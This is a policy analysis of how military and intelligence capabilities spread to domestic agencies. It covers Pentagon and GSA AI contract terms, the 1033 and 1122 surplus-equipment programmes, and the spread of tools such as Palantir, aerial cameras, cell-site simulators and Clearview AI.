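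There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the documents carried a draft label. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the amendment, with the same number. It is therefore unclear what OpenAI signed, but its own explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

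The request matters for the spread of capabilities because, as with Claude Gov, any copy of the weights would keep a lower refusal rate produced by training.

Under the original July 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could also give all four companies test data and briefings on military missions and threats, while the companies would advise it on AI strategy and join its simulated crises. The stated aim was to refine models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this closeness "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have set. The doubt is reasonable, but "autonomous systems" can also cover navigation or supply vehicles, so the phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI agreed to build the weapons they said they would not support.

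In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks. DW counted seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumed that the others had accepted OpenAI's terms, but the terms may differ between companies. One company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), and a Pentagon official said some formal contracts were still to come.

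Anthropic never agreed to give up its restriction, but with so many other suppliers available, this did little to limit the military's options.

### GSA's AI clause

The Pentagon negotiated with a handful of companies, while GSA proposed putting similar terms into a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause could have widened permitted use across many agencies without a separate negotiation over each product. GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026, about a week after the break with Anthropic. It used a process for updating its purchasing schedules that allowed only a short time for comment.

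These schedules are standing contracts from which agencies can order. They normally include the vendor's standard commercial licence, but the March draft did not mention such terms, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor policy.

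The draft also barred an AI system from refusing to produce answers or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor would probably have had to remove a filter that enforced its own policy, but might have been allowed to keep refusals trained into the weights. The draft didn't specify what should happen if the model still refused a lawful request.

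The draft would also have affected developers that had no contract with the government. Suppose a reseller sells an agency access to a model, and the developer's policy forbids predictive policing. Under the March terms, the reseller would have promised the agency any lawful use and taken responsibility for the developer's compliance. If the developer blocked a predictive policing request, the reseller could be in breach. Flow-down terms ordinarily pass a developer's restrictions on to the final user, but this reseller would have had to either persuade the developer to waive its policy or stop selling the model to the government.

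The draft allowed developers' staff to look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. This would have protected confidential records, but it would have made it hard for developers to monitor how agencies used the wider permission or to investigate suspected misuse.

Many buyers could have been eligible for the broad licence, because the draft defined "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through GSA, which can include state and local bodies such as police forces. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the licence for a particular order. A large developer might have used such an agreement to restore a restriction, but a small reseller would have had much less leverage.

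The draft would have allowed more uses within government, but in one respect it would have slowed the spread of capabilities, by making it harder to turn government work into a commercial product. The government would have had exclusive use of any customised model that a company developed for it under the contract, and the company could not have reused the model for other customers without written permission.

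GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June, after strong objections from industry. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It was also limited to the product's commercially available features. The draft also dropped the ban on refusals based on vendor policy, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* confirms. The June draft doesn't guarantee that a developer can keep its restrictions, but it requires an agency to specify what it wants to do with the model, so the developer can see the proposed use and decline the order.

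GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. For now it is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's normal regulations that GSA can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. She describes the changes in detail and does not mention the March licence or the ban on refusals returning.

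The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms, including company policies, terms of service and agreements that users accept with a click, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause mainly protects government data, so a vendor can't rely on its standard terms to train models on an agency's documents if the clause forbids it. A usage policy that bans autonomous weapons doesn't conflict with data protection rules, so it would still apply unless another part of the clause or contract required the vendor to allow that use.

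Agencies may still have ways to apply pressure. The clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to ensure factual accuracy and objectivity. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use of a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026) that the accuracy requirement leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", but he considered the final text much better than the earlier drafts. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

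### Who should decide what is permitted

The government's case for "any lawful use" starts with democratic authority. Voters can remove a president or change Congress, and courts can stop an agency that breaks the law, but neither has similar power over Anthropic's usage policy. If a company can forbid a lawful military operation, its unelected executives gain a veto over public policy.

There is also a practical case for these terms. The Pentagon now buys from at least seven AI companies. If each defines surveillance or an autonomous weapon in its own way, an officer who combines several models has to follow several sets of private rules. The companies can also change those rules. OpenAI banned military use in its terms until 2024, and Google dropped a ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. A military that depends on a supplier has reason to want permissions that won't change with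 the company's leadership or public opinion.

These arguments give the government a good reason to reject restrictive terms and buy elsewhere, but they don't justify punishing a company for offering them. A company that is refused a contract can still find other customers, whereas one given a supply-chain designation can also lose business with the government's other contractors. The government therefore needs a separate security argument for a designation. The California court saw retaliation in one designation, while the appeals court in Washington accepted a security argument for the other.

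Amodei objected to "all lawful use" because he thought current law left gaps. Surveillance is the clearest example. American agencies need a warrant to get some location records from a phone company, but they have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. When analysts had to examine the data by hand, the cost of their time limited how many people an agency could follow. A model that can connect millions of records removes much of that limit, even though the law stays the same. Each purchase and search might be lawful, yet together they could amount to the mass surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prohibit.

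American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, and many of the limits on the Pentagon's use of them come from its own policy. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore leaves the Pentagon to write many of the rules it must follow. The laws of war still apply, but they regulate how an attack is conducted and don't require a human to approve every shot.

Democratic control also depends on the public being able to find out what the government does. Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress and the public often can't tell whether military AI use follows the laws of war, and that even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor proprietary systems properly. They report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing civilian harm. This weakens the claim that public oversight of lawful use is already effective.

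Developers would not necessarily be good overseers. They have commercial interests, and on classified networks they may know less than the officials they are supposed to restrain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she called for independent assessment. A company has the same conflict when it decides whether a customer worth $200 million to it has broken its rules.

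The strongest arguments on both sides favor legislation. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance with purchased data, or required human approval for certain attacks, the limit would have democratic authority and would apply no matter which model the Pentagon bought. Until then, such limits may exist only in a developer's contract, and the Pentagon can avoid them by choosing another supplier.

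## Surplus equipment and shared purchasing

Governments hand equipment on to agencies that never dealt with its maker. In the best-known American scheme, the 1033 programme, the Pentagon gives police forces military property it no longer needs. The smaller 1122 programme lets police buy new equipment at federal prices. Both date from the 1990s, so there is a long record of how well thousands of small agencies keep to the programmes' conditions.

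### How the 1033 programme works

A military unit that no longer needs an item turns it in to the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles the Pentagon's supplies and disposals. The item then enters a 42-day cycle, in which military units have first claim for 14 days. Police forces and several other groups, including fire services and a scheme that supplies computers to schools, can request it during the same period and get it if no unit wants it. Since August 2025, police requests have ranked ahead of those from the other groups, according to Joy's *Removing roadblocks* (2026). Other federal agencies and state governments can then request whatever is left.

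Before a police force can apply, its state governor must appoint a coordinator, who signs an agreement with the Defense Logistics Agency and a matching one with each force. The force chooses items from an online list and explains how it will use each one. The coordinator and the agency's programme office must both approve the request. The equipment is free, but the force pays for shipping and upkeep.

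The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* divide surplus military property into two classes. Controlled property has military uses and includes rifles, night-vision equipment and armoured vehicles. The Pentagon lends it to police forces and has traditionally kept ownership, so a force must return any item it no longer needs. To get controlled property, a force also needs the consent of its city council or a similar body, published rules for using the equipment, and yearly training. The military removes sensitive technology, such as communications gear, from vehicles and aircraft before handing them over. Non-controlled property consists of things anyone might buy, such as tools, office furniture, cameras and computers. The police force becomes the owner of these items, and they drop out of the federal records. The agency destroys controlled items that nobody claims by the end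 of the cycle and may sell unclaimed non-controlled items to the public.

Each state must certify a complete inventory every year. Federal inspectors visit every participating state every two years and check the property of selected forces. A force that breaks the rules can lose access to certain items, or the programme office can suspend or expel it. An expelled force must return all its controlled property.

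Since it began, the programme has transferred equipment that originally cost more than $8.4 billion, including $164 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*. The military sometimes paid these prices decades ago, so they overstate what the equipment is worth now. Counting items instead gives too little weight to expensive equipment. Tactical vehicles make up less than 1% of transfers, but in May 2020 police held 1,105 mine-resistant vehicles that had cost $748 million, about 40% of the original cost of all the property the Pentagon was still tracking.

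The Pentagon has begun to give up some of its control over the surplus equipment it gives police. Until October 2025, it kept ownership of non-controlled items for a year after handing them over. Now police own nearly all of them as soon as they receive them. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave a Michigan sheriff's office full ownership of two small arms, and in April it gave a Michigan police department ownership of another 17. Michigan is the trial for a wider change that could cover about 40,000 weapons. Wisconsin Emergency Management's *LESO Program State Plan of Operations* (2018) had stated that ownership of controlled property would stay with the Pentagon "in perpetuity". Michigan's coordinator welcomed the new policy because police will no longer have to report every damaged or modified weapon. Under the policy, the Pentagon also can't recall those weapons as their owner.

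### Changes of policy from 2015 to 2026

The list of surplus equipment police may receive has changed with almost every president. The Pentagon already barred many items under its own policy, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. President Obama set out to tighten the limits after 2014 television footage showed heavily armed officers facing protesters in Ferguson, Missouri.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
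|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | President Obama orders a review, which produces a list of prohibited equipment | Police return 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets |
| August 2017 | President Trump revokes Obama's order | Tracked vehicles and bayonets become available again |
| January 2021 | Congress bans transfers of bayonets, most grenades, and armed drones and tracked combat vehicles | The programme office recalls 63 bayonets from five agencies |
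| May 2022 | President Biden restores the 2015 limits and adds a ban on silencers | Police return 240 silencers, which the Pentagon destroys |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order | Silencers come off the prohibited list, and extra checks on armoured vehicles end |
| April 2025 | Trump orders agencies to give local police more surplus | Police requests gain priority, and ownership passes sooner |

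The recalls were possible because the Pentagon still owned the equipment and had a list of who held it. The bans Congress passed in 2021 are still in force, but each president's order lasted only until an opponent took office.

Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia wants to put much stricter limits into law, and introduced his latest bill, H.R. 7766, on 3 March 2026. The *Stop Militarizing Law Enforcement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban transfers of automatic firearms, mine-resistant vehicles and silencers, among other things. The ban would still apply to an item if one agency passed it to another. Agencies could never own controlled property, which would end the Michigan experiment. They would also have to return equipment within 30 days if the Justice Department investigated them for using it to violate civil liberties.

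Johnson has introduced versions of the bill since 2014. The House passed some of them as part of larger policing bills, but none became law, according to Law Officer's *1033 Military Equipment Program Targeted Again By Congress* (2026). The current version lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Police organisations oppose such limits because small and rural forces could not otherwise afford protective vehicles for dangerous arrests or shootings.

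### How well the conditions held

The 1033 programme's rules include more safeguards than most AI contracts do. They define who can receive equipment, require two approvals for most requests and a stated purpose for each item, and provide for regular inspections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still got past these safeguards using a fake website and some emails.

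GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes a test in which investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency and applied to join the programme in late 2016. The programme office asked them to correct some details and name the law that had created their agency, so they made up a section of the U.S. Code. The office admitted the agency in early 2017 without telephoning or visiting it, and approved its requests for equipment less than a week after receiving them.

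An investigator then drove away with more than 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million. They included night-vision goggles, as well as simulated rifles and pipe bombs that someone could have made lethal with parts from ordinary shops. Staff at two of the three warehouses didn't check his identification. One warehouse gave him 51 infrared illuminators, though he had asked for 48.

Because the fake agency posed as a federal one, it could apply directly to the programme office. A fake town police department would also have had to fool a state coordinator, who might have known that the town didn't exist. But the weakness at the warehouses applied to every kind of applicant, and it wasn't new. GAO (2006) had already sent investigators posing as contractors into two of the Pentagon's surplus warehouses, where they obtained about $1.1 million in sensitive equipment, including two launcher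 mounts for shoulder-fired missiles.

The Defense Logistics Agency accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It introduced a fuller application form, required each federal agency to appoint a coordinator, and retrained its warehouse staff. The agency's inspector general then ran seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the fixes effective. GAO closed the recommendations as implemented.

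These fixes make it harder for impostors to get in, but a real police force can also ignore the conditions. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Excess Property Issued Through the Department of Defense Law Enforcement* (2020) examined 15 police agencies in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. All 15 gave examples of equipment that had helped them, such as a helicopter for search and rescue. But 14 had also obtained property that wasn't supporting police work. Selmer, a Tennessee town with 18 full-time officers, had received property, including 38 laptops and 154 screwdrivers, through 1,912 requests. An official there said that about 80% of the property had never been used, and that he had asked for extra because it was free.

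Five of the agencies had obtained non-controlled items that they might sell or pass to forces outside the programme. Police in Lawrenceburg, Tennessee, waited a year, as the rules then required, and sold $43,324 worth of such property in about five months. A Pentagon official told the auditors that the wait was meant to discourage police from requesting goods just to sell them. The 2025 change abolished the waiting period for nearly all non-controlled property.

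Fifteen agencies are too few to estimate how common this is nationally, but the auditors also saw why inspectors would miss it. On the visits the auditors watched, the inspectors counted the equipment but never asked whether anyone was using it. The inspectors also concentrated on agencies with many firearms, which is sensible if they can visit only a few. In Tennessee, they checked 22% of the guns by visiting 28 of the 246 agencies.

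Counting caught some problems, and between 2017 and 2020 the programme office restricted 79 agencies and three states for reasons such as missing weapons and theft. But in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), a request for new software, the office still complained of a "lack of visibility into past and current property transfers".

### Biometric devices sold with their records

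Surplus electronics can hold data more sensitive than the device itself. In December 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that its researchers had bought six American military biometric devices on eBay. Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq had used such devices to scan people's fingerprints, irises and faces and compare them with watch lists.

One device still held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. The storage wasn't encrypted, and a standard password from published documentation opened it. Some of the people were wanted by American forces. Others had apparently worked for those forces or just passed through a checkpoint. After the Taliban returned to power in 2021, a record of working with the Americans could endanger an Afghan.

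The Defense Logistics Agency told the New York Times that the military was supposed to destroy such equipment when it was no longer needed. The Texas surplus dealer who sold the device said it had come from an auction of government equipment. So the rule was adequate, but someone failed to follow it. The military could buy the device back, but this would not undo the leak, because every previous owner could have copied the records.

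### Whether the equipment reduced crime

Lax record-keeping might be tolerable if military equipment makes the public safer. When the Trump administration lifted Obama's restrictions in 2017, it said the equipment did make the public safer and cited two economic studies published that year.

One of them, Bove and Gavrilova's *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, addressed the problem that police may ask for equipment because crime is rising, which could make the equipment look harmful in a simple comparison. It used changes in national military spending, which do not depend on crime in any particular county, together with differences in how likely each county was to receive military aid. It concluded that the aid reduced street crime, probably by deterring offenders. The other study, by Matthew Harris and colleagues, also reported benefits and found no effect on killings by police.

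A different group of researchers reported a more worrying result in The Monkey Cage's *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017). Using a statistical model that controlled for income, crime, drug use and population, they estimated that a county going from no military equipment to about $2.5 million worth would see more than twice as many civilians killed by police the next year.

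Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, re-examined the two economic studies that had found that the equipment reduced crime. Those studies relied on data released in 2014 that grouped equipment by county, but the Pentagon gives equipment to individual police agencies. If crime falls in a city while a suburb in the same county receives armoured vehicles, county totals can make it look as if the suburb's vehicles reduced the city's crime. When Gunderson and colleagues used newer data for individual agencies, they found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

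The public inventory also lists only what police hold on a given day, so a researcher who treats it as a history will miss whatever they have already returned. If a force received ten rifles in 2010 and returned them in 2013, a 2014 inventory would show none, and the researcher would wrongly assume that the force had none in 2011. Lowande (2020), in *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, followed individual items through 22 versions of the inventory, using 3.8 million records. Forces returned or destroyed about one in five weapons within five years.

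Lowande then used Obama's recall as a natural experiment. Some forces lost equipment while others kept theirs, for arbitrary reasons probably unrelated to crime. He compared how crime changed in the two groups and found negligible differences. Mummolo, who reviewed both re-analyses in *Re-evaluating police militarization*, reports that losing equipment also had no discernible effect on assaults on officers or officers' deaths.

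This is the most convincing design of the group, but the recall covered only tracked vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets, so it can't show what would happen if police lost their rifles or wheeled armoured vehicles. The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) points out that the faults in the inventory also undermine the finding that equipment made police more violent. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that the equipment reduces crime, and doesn't settle whether it does harm.

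### Buying new equipment through the 1122 programme

Police can buy new equipment as well as receive military surplus. Under the 1122 programme, which began in 1994, state and local agencies can buy through federal purchasing channels for counter-drug work, homeland security and emergencies. The average discount is about 20%, according to The Intercept's *An Obscure Military Program Helps Local Cops Buy Armored Cars and Spyware*. Police own what they buy, so the Pentagon can't recall it as it could loaned equipment.

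The Army runs the programme but publishes no central list of purchases. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, an advocacy group that wants Congress to abolish the programme, therefore asked 125 state and local jurisdictions for their records. It published the results in October 2025 as *Waging War, Wasting Funds*. Nineteen jurisdictions supplied usable data, covering $126.87 million in purchases.

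Unarmoured vehicles accounted for 63% of the spending. Police also spent about $6 million on 16 armoured trucks and more than $8 million on surveillance technology. A counterterrorism unit of the Texas state police bought a $1.5 million licence for surveillance software, and another agency bought a covert camera system for $89,000.

Lillian Mauldin, the group's co-founder, guessed that total spending was above $500 million. The true total is almost certainly higher than $127 million, since most jurisdictions sent nothing, but the 19 that replied may have kept better records or bought more than the rest. The group's political aim doesn't make its figures wrong, and they remain the most detailed available because the Army had not fulfilled the group's information request from about three years earlier.

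The software licence is the purchase most relevant to customer-specific restrictions, because the software company can write separate terms for each police force and refuse to renew. Police who buy through a federal channel get a lower price, but they don't necessarily get the permissions that a federal agency negotiated for itself.

### What surplus AI would consist of

When an agency stops paying for a hosted AI model, its access ends, and it has no surplus to pass on to a police force. But an agency that runs AI on its own machines will eventually have surplus to dispose of.

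Servers are the most obvious example of surplus AI equipment. The chips that run AI models are expensive, and an agency that replaces them after a few years may have hardware that a police force or university would want. The hardware comes with no usage policy, so a police force could use it to run any open-weight model, including one whose licence forbids police surveillance.

The disks inside are a greater risk. A server from a disconnected military network might contain the model weights, officers' prompts, and the files the model searched to answer them. If nobody erased the disks, the next owner would get the data too, as the buyers of the biometric devices did. The 1033 rules class ordinary computers as non-controlled property, which suits the hardware but not the data it may hold. An agency can reduce the risk by encrypting the disks from the start and destroying the key before disposal,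 which makes the data unreadable even if nobody wipes it.

Old model versions are harder to classify. Unlike a truck the army discards, which has usually worn out to some degree, an old model works as well as it did when new and is surplus only because a better one exists. An intelligence service might reasonably think that last year's model would be useful to a border agency, and passing it on would cost almost nothing. But the border agency would also receive any reduction in refusals meant for intelligence analysts. Developers sometimes release older models' weights themselves, but in those cases they are deciding what to do with a model they made for the public.

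The military strips sensitive technology from vehicles before passing them on. An agency can do something similar with an AI model only if the fine-tuning is stored in a separate file, because it can then delete that file before passing the model on. A developer that expects its model to remain in use after the first contract could therefore deliver the customer's adaptations separately and require the customer to delete the whole model when that contract ends.

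It would be hard to check that the customer had done so. Pentagon inspectors verify a rifle by finding it and reading its serial number, and a rifle in the police armoury can't also be somewhere else. Finding a model on the right server proves only that the agency still has one copy. Access logs and limits on who can export files would be more informative, but the agency would usually control them.

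Shared purchasing carries over to AI most directly, and it doesn't require anyone to own a copy. A central buyer can negotiate a price for many agencies, and federal AI contract terms can also cover state and local bodies. This helps small agencies that could never bargain with a large developer alone. In 2016, about 30% of the state and local forces in the 1033 programme had ten or fewer officers, according to GAO. A force that small is unlikely to have anyone who can audit an AI system or notice that a colleague is using it for a forbidden purpose.

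How far capabilities spread through a shared contract depends largely on whether it covers only the price or also the permitted uses. A developer can offer everyone the same discount while requiring each agency to apply separately for sensitive uses, with its own account and logs. If the contract instead gives every buyer the permissions that the most powerful one obtained, a small-town police force could receive terms written for a federal intelligence service without having to explain why it needs them.

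## Commercial spin-offs from military and intelligence work

Suppliers can also spread a capability by turning one customer's project into a product for others. Surveillance companies have built businesses this way. The first customer can restrict what happens to its data and to software it paid for, but has much less control over what the supplier learned. Some large customers of AI developers now fear that the developers will learn from what they type into the models.

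### Why suppliers reuse one customer's work

Developing a tool is expensive, while supplying it to one more customer often costs little. Suppose a company spends $20 million developing software that maps connections between suspects, then $1 million installing and supporting it for each customer. If F is the development cost, n the number of customers and c the cost of serving each one, then

average cost per customer = F/n + c.

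The average cost per customer is $21 million with one customer and $3 million with ten. An agency that insists on being the only user must therefore pay the whole development cost or find a supplier willing to lose money. A supplier that expects later sales may accept a low price for the first contract, but it will resist any restriction that would block those sales.

AI developers spread the fixed cost of training a model over a huge number of ordinary users. An agency that wanted a leading model to itself would have to pay that whole cost, which is probably why even intelligence services buy adaptations of commercial models.

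A supplier that kept the rights to its code can easily reuse it for other customers. An army and a police force can use the same search and mapping functions, each with a connector to its own database. Even if the contract forbids reuse, the engineers can write a similar program faster the second time because they know which designs failed. Trade secret law can stop them from taking documents or particular secrets, but it generally lets them use their skills and experience in their next job.

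A reputation for military use also helps a supplier sell to police, who can rarely test a product thoroughly themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline* describes contractors offering pilot programmes to police and border agencies and adapting military products for them. Skydio, an American drone maker, persuaded police officers to recommend its drones to other departments and appear in its promotional material. More than 1,000 American law enforcement and security agencies now use its drones, which have also been used in combat in Gaza and Ukraine. The wars gave Skydio a selling point but not its original technology, since the company started out selling to consumers.

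Data can also flow from civilian users to military products. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 2012 Google experiment that used pictures of street names and traffic signs in the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The answers helped Google label images for training, and a company that gets better at recognising images can sell that skill to an army. Chen and colleagues don't trace these labels to a military system, but the people solving the puzzles could not rule out that use.

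### Siri and Palantir

Apple's voice assistant, Siri, grew out of military research. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding software assistants that could learn from their users and help commanders manage information. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led the largest project, CALO. It involved about 300 researchers and cost roughly $150 million over five years.

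SRI set up Siri as a separate company in December 2007. One of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had been a leading engineer on CALO. Venture capital firms invested about $24 million in Siri, which released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and cancelled the planned versions for rival phones. In 2011 Apple built Siri into its own phones and withdrew the separate app.

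The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets non-profits, universities and small companies own the inventions they make with federal money, while the government keeps a licence to use them, so Siri's founders didn't have to evade any restriction. The people and ideas that moved from CALO to Siri are easier to trace than the code. CALO was a sprawling research system with parts from many institutions, whereas the first Siri app did a few practical jobs, such as booking a restaurant table.

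Palantir went from intelligence work to policing. Peter Thiel and his co-founders started the company in 2003, drawing partly on ideas from PayPal's fraud-detection software. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA had created, invested about $2 million, and intelligence analysts tried early versions and suggested changes. In-Q-Tel looks for companies that can also sell commercially, because other buyers then share the cost of products the agencies need.

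Palantir released its Gotham platform in 2008, and the American military used it in Iraq and Afghanistan to predict where insurgents would plant bombs. The company also marketed Gotham to police, and according to Responsible Statecraft, hundreds of police departments can now use it to analyse data on civilians' whereabouts. New Orleans police used Palantir's software for about six years before The Verge revealed the arrangement in 2018. The city had received the software free, so the city council never had to vote on a purchase.

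Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a $41 million contract for case-management software in 2014 and a $30 million contract in spring 2025 to help track undocumented immigrants. Palantir's military sales also continued to grow. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2025 for data and AI tools.

Palantir's history fits the boomerang thesis better than Siri's does, because domestic agencies adopted a tool that soldiers had used abroad. The fit is imperfect, though, because some of the ideas were commercial ones from PayPal. The software for connecting records spread to new customers, as In-Q-Tel had wanted. Each customer brought its own data, so an intelligence service could keep its records secret.

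### Aerial cameras from Iraq to Baltimore

A wide-area aerial camera captures many square miles in each image, usually about once a second. If a bomb explodes, an analyst can go back through the images to see where the car that carried it came from, or forward to see where the people who planted it went. The US Army first deployed such a system in Iraq in 2006. Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer who had worked on a similar one, later founded Persistent Surveillance Systems in Ohio and offered the technique to police.

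Baltimore police used the company's planes for several months in 2016 without telling the public. News reports exposed the flights that August, and the city stopped them after an outcry. In December 2019 the police commissioner announced a six-month trial, this time with public presentations and outside evaluators. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, paid the $3.7 million cost.

The planes covered about 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, according to *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit's ruling on the trial program. The contract between the police and the company set limits that the technology did not require. The planes could fly only in daylight, and each person or vehicle could appear as only one pixel. Analysts could work only on murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, and could not follow anyone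 in real time except in an emergency. The company was to keep images for 45 days.

The 45-day limit failed almost at once. The Policing Project, a group at New York University that audited the trial, found that the company kept every image from the first three months because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the programme. After that, if police asked about a crime that the cameras had recorded, the company kept all of that day's images indefinitely. Baltimore had so many cases that this applied to most days. The contract did not require anyone to delete anything or set out a process for doing so.

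The one-pixel limit also protected people less than it seemed to, because the contract allowed analysts to combine the aerial images with street cameras and number-plate readers. An analyst could follow a dot until it passed a street camera, then look at the person or car close up. According to Vice's *Baltimore Police Lied About Almost Every Aspect of Its Spy Plane Program*, the police had told the public and a court that the programme could not gather identifying information such as number plates.

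1619 Education describes the same audit more mildly, saying that the police mostly kept to the contract and their public statements, "with a few significant deviations". Both descriptions can be fair. The police obeyed most of the contract's clauses, but the retention limit they broke was among the most important, because stored images let police reconstruct people's movements later.

After more than 700 hours of trial flights, police credited the images with helping in just one arrest, according to the Pulitzer Center. The cameras had also recorded large Black Lives Matter protests. By the end of the trial, analysts had produced briefings for about 200 cases, 150 of which were still open. The city did not renew the programme. In early 2021 the police and the company deleted most of the images but kept the 14.2% that covered times and places linked to investigations.

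In June 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled against the city by eight votes to seven. The majority held that police could use the images to work out the whole of people's movements, so looking at them without a warrant was an unconstitutional search. The court also rejected the city's argument that the case was moot because the flights had ended, since the police could still use what they had kept.

According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that brought the case, a settlement in February 2022 barred Baltimore from running a similar programme and prohibited police from accessing the remaining data, with exceptions such as existing prosecutions. The storage limit in the contract had not been enforced, but outsiders could enforce the court ruling and settlement. Both came only after the cameras had recorded the city for six months.

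### Cell-site simulators and secrecy agreements

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers, and police can then use the strength and direction of a phone's signal to locate the phone. The best-known model is the StingRay, made by the Harris Corporation, now L3Harris. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company originally designed these devices for the military, which used them in Iraq and Afghanistan. A simulator picks up every phone in the area, so police looking for one suspect also collect data from bystanders.

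The devices transmit radio signals, so Harris needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission. The commission allowed sales only to public safety and law enforcement agencies, and required state and local police to coordinate with the FBI before acquiring the devices. The FBI then made police sign secrecy agreements, arguing that criminals would learn to avoid the devices if details became public.

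In 2015, a civil liberties lawsuit forced the release of an agreement signed by the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York. The agreement barred the office from revealing information about the device, even in court, without the FBI's permission. If the FBI asked, the office had to seek dismissal of a criminal case to avoid disclosure. The agreement did little to restrict whom police could use the device on.

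This secrecy lasted for years. In Baltimore, a detective testified in 2015 that the police had used the devices about 4,300 times since 2007. Prosecutors there and elsewhere had withdrawn evidence when defence lawyers pressed for details. Police had sometimes told judges only that they wanted phone company records, so the judges couldn't know what they were approving.

Courts gradually undermined the agreements. In State v. Andrews (2016), a Maryland appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to use a simulator and criticised the secrecy agreement for keeping relevant facts from the judge. The Justice Department had adopted a policy in September 2015 that generally required federal agents to get a warrant, and the Department of Homeland Security followed a month later. In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general found that the Secret Service and immigration investigators had not always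 complied.

The limit on who could buy the device also gave incomplete protection, because it covered only equipment that Harris sold. Anyone with enough skill could build a similar device without dealing with Harris or the FBI. In 2010 a security researcher demonstrated a home-made version that had cost about $1,500, and in 2018 the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged signs of unauthorised simulators in Washington.

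### Clearview AI and private customers

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers. When a user uploads a picture of a stranger, the software looks for similar sets and returns links to matching photographs, which often reveal the person's name.

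Some of the first users of Clearview's facial recognition app were private individuals, and the company did not start with a secret government project. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Clearview had let investors and wealthy acquaintances try the app. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, used it to identify a man who was having dinner with his daughter.

In February 2020, when Clearview was publicly presenting its app as a tool for law enforcement, BuzzFeed News obtained a client list that included Macy's, Walmart and the National Basketball Association alongside police forces and federal agencies. Some organisations on the list had only used free trials, and some said they had no formal relationship with Clearview. Still, people at many private companies had searched its database. The restriction to law enforcement was Clearview's own policy, so it could make exceptions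 whenever it wanted.

The ACLU and other groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. Clearview promised in May 2020 to cancel its private customers' accounts, and a settlement in May 2022 made a similar limit binding. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database. For five years, it also bars the company from giving access to Illinois state and local agencies, including police. The settlement also ended free trials for officers whose employers didn't know about them.

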